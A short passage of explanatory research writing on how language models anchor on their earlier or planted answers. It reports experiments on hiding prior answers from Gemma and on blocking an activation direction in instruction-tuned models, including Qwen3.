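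A designer can also keep forecasts and earlier answers out of the context in which the model chooses. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with Gemma. Without advice, the model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated when its first answer was hidden, but too high by 0.21 when the answer was shown. When advice favoured the other option, hiding the answer made the model too easy to sway, and its confidence fell about 2.6 times as much as the advice justified. Showing the answer partly prevented this overreaction.

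Researchers can also try to remove a commitment from the model's internal activity, since hiding text can't remove a leaning that the model forms from the question itself. Armstrong found a single direction in each model's activity that carried most of a planted answer's influence. In the 19 models trained to follow instructions, blocking this direction everywhere except at the first token left at most 14% of the effect and did little damage to general language ability in nearly all of them. However, the same direction also affected how the models answered questions on their own, and blocking it reversed more than a third of those answers in two small Qwen3 models.
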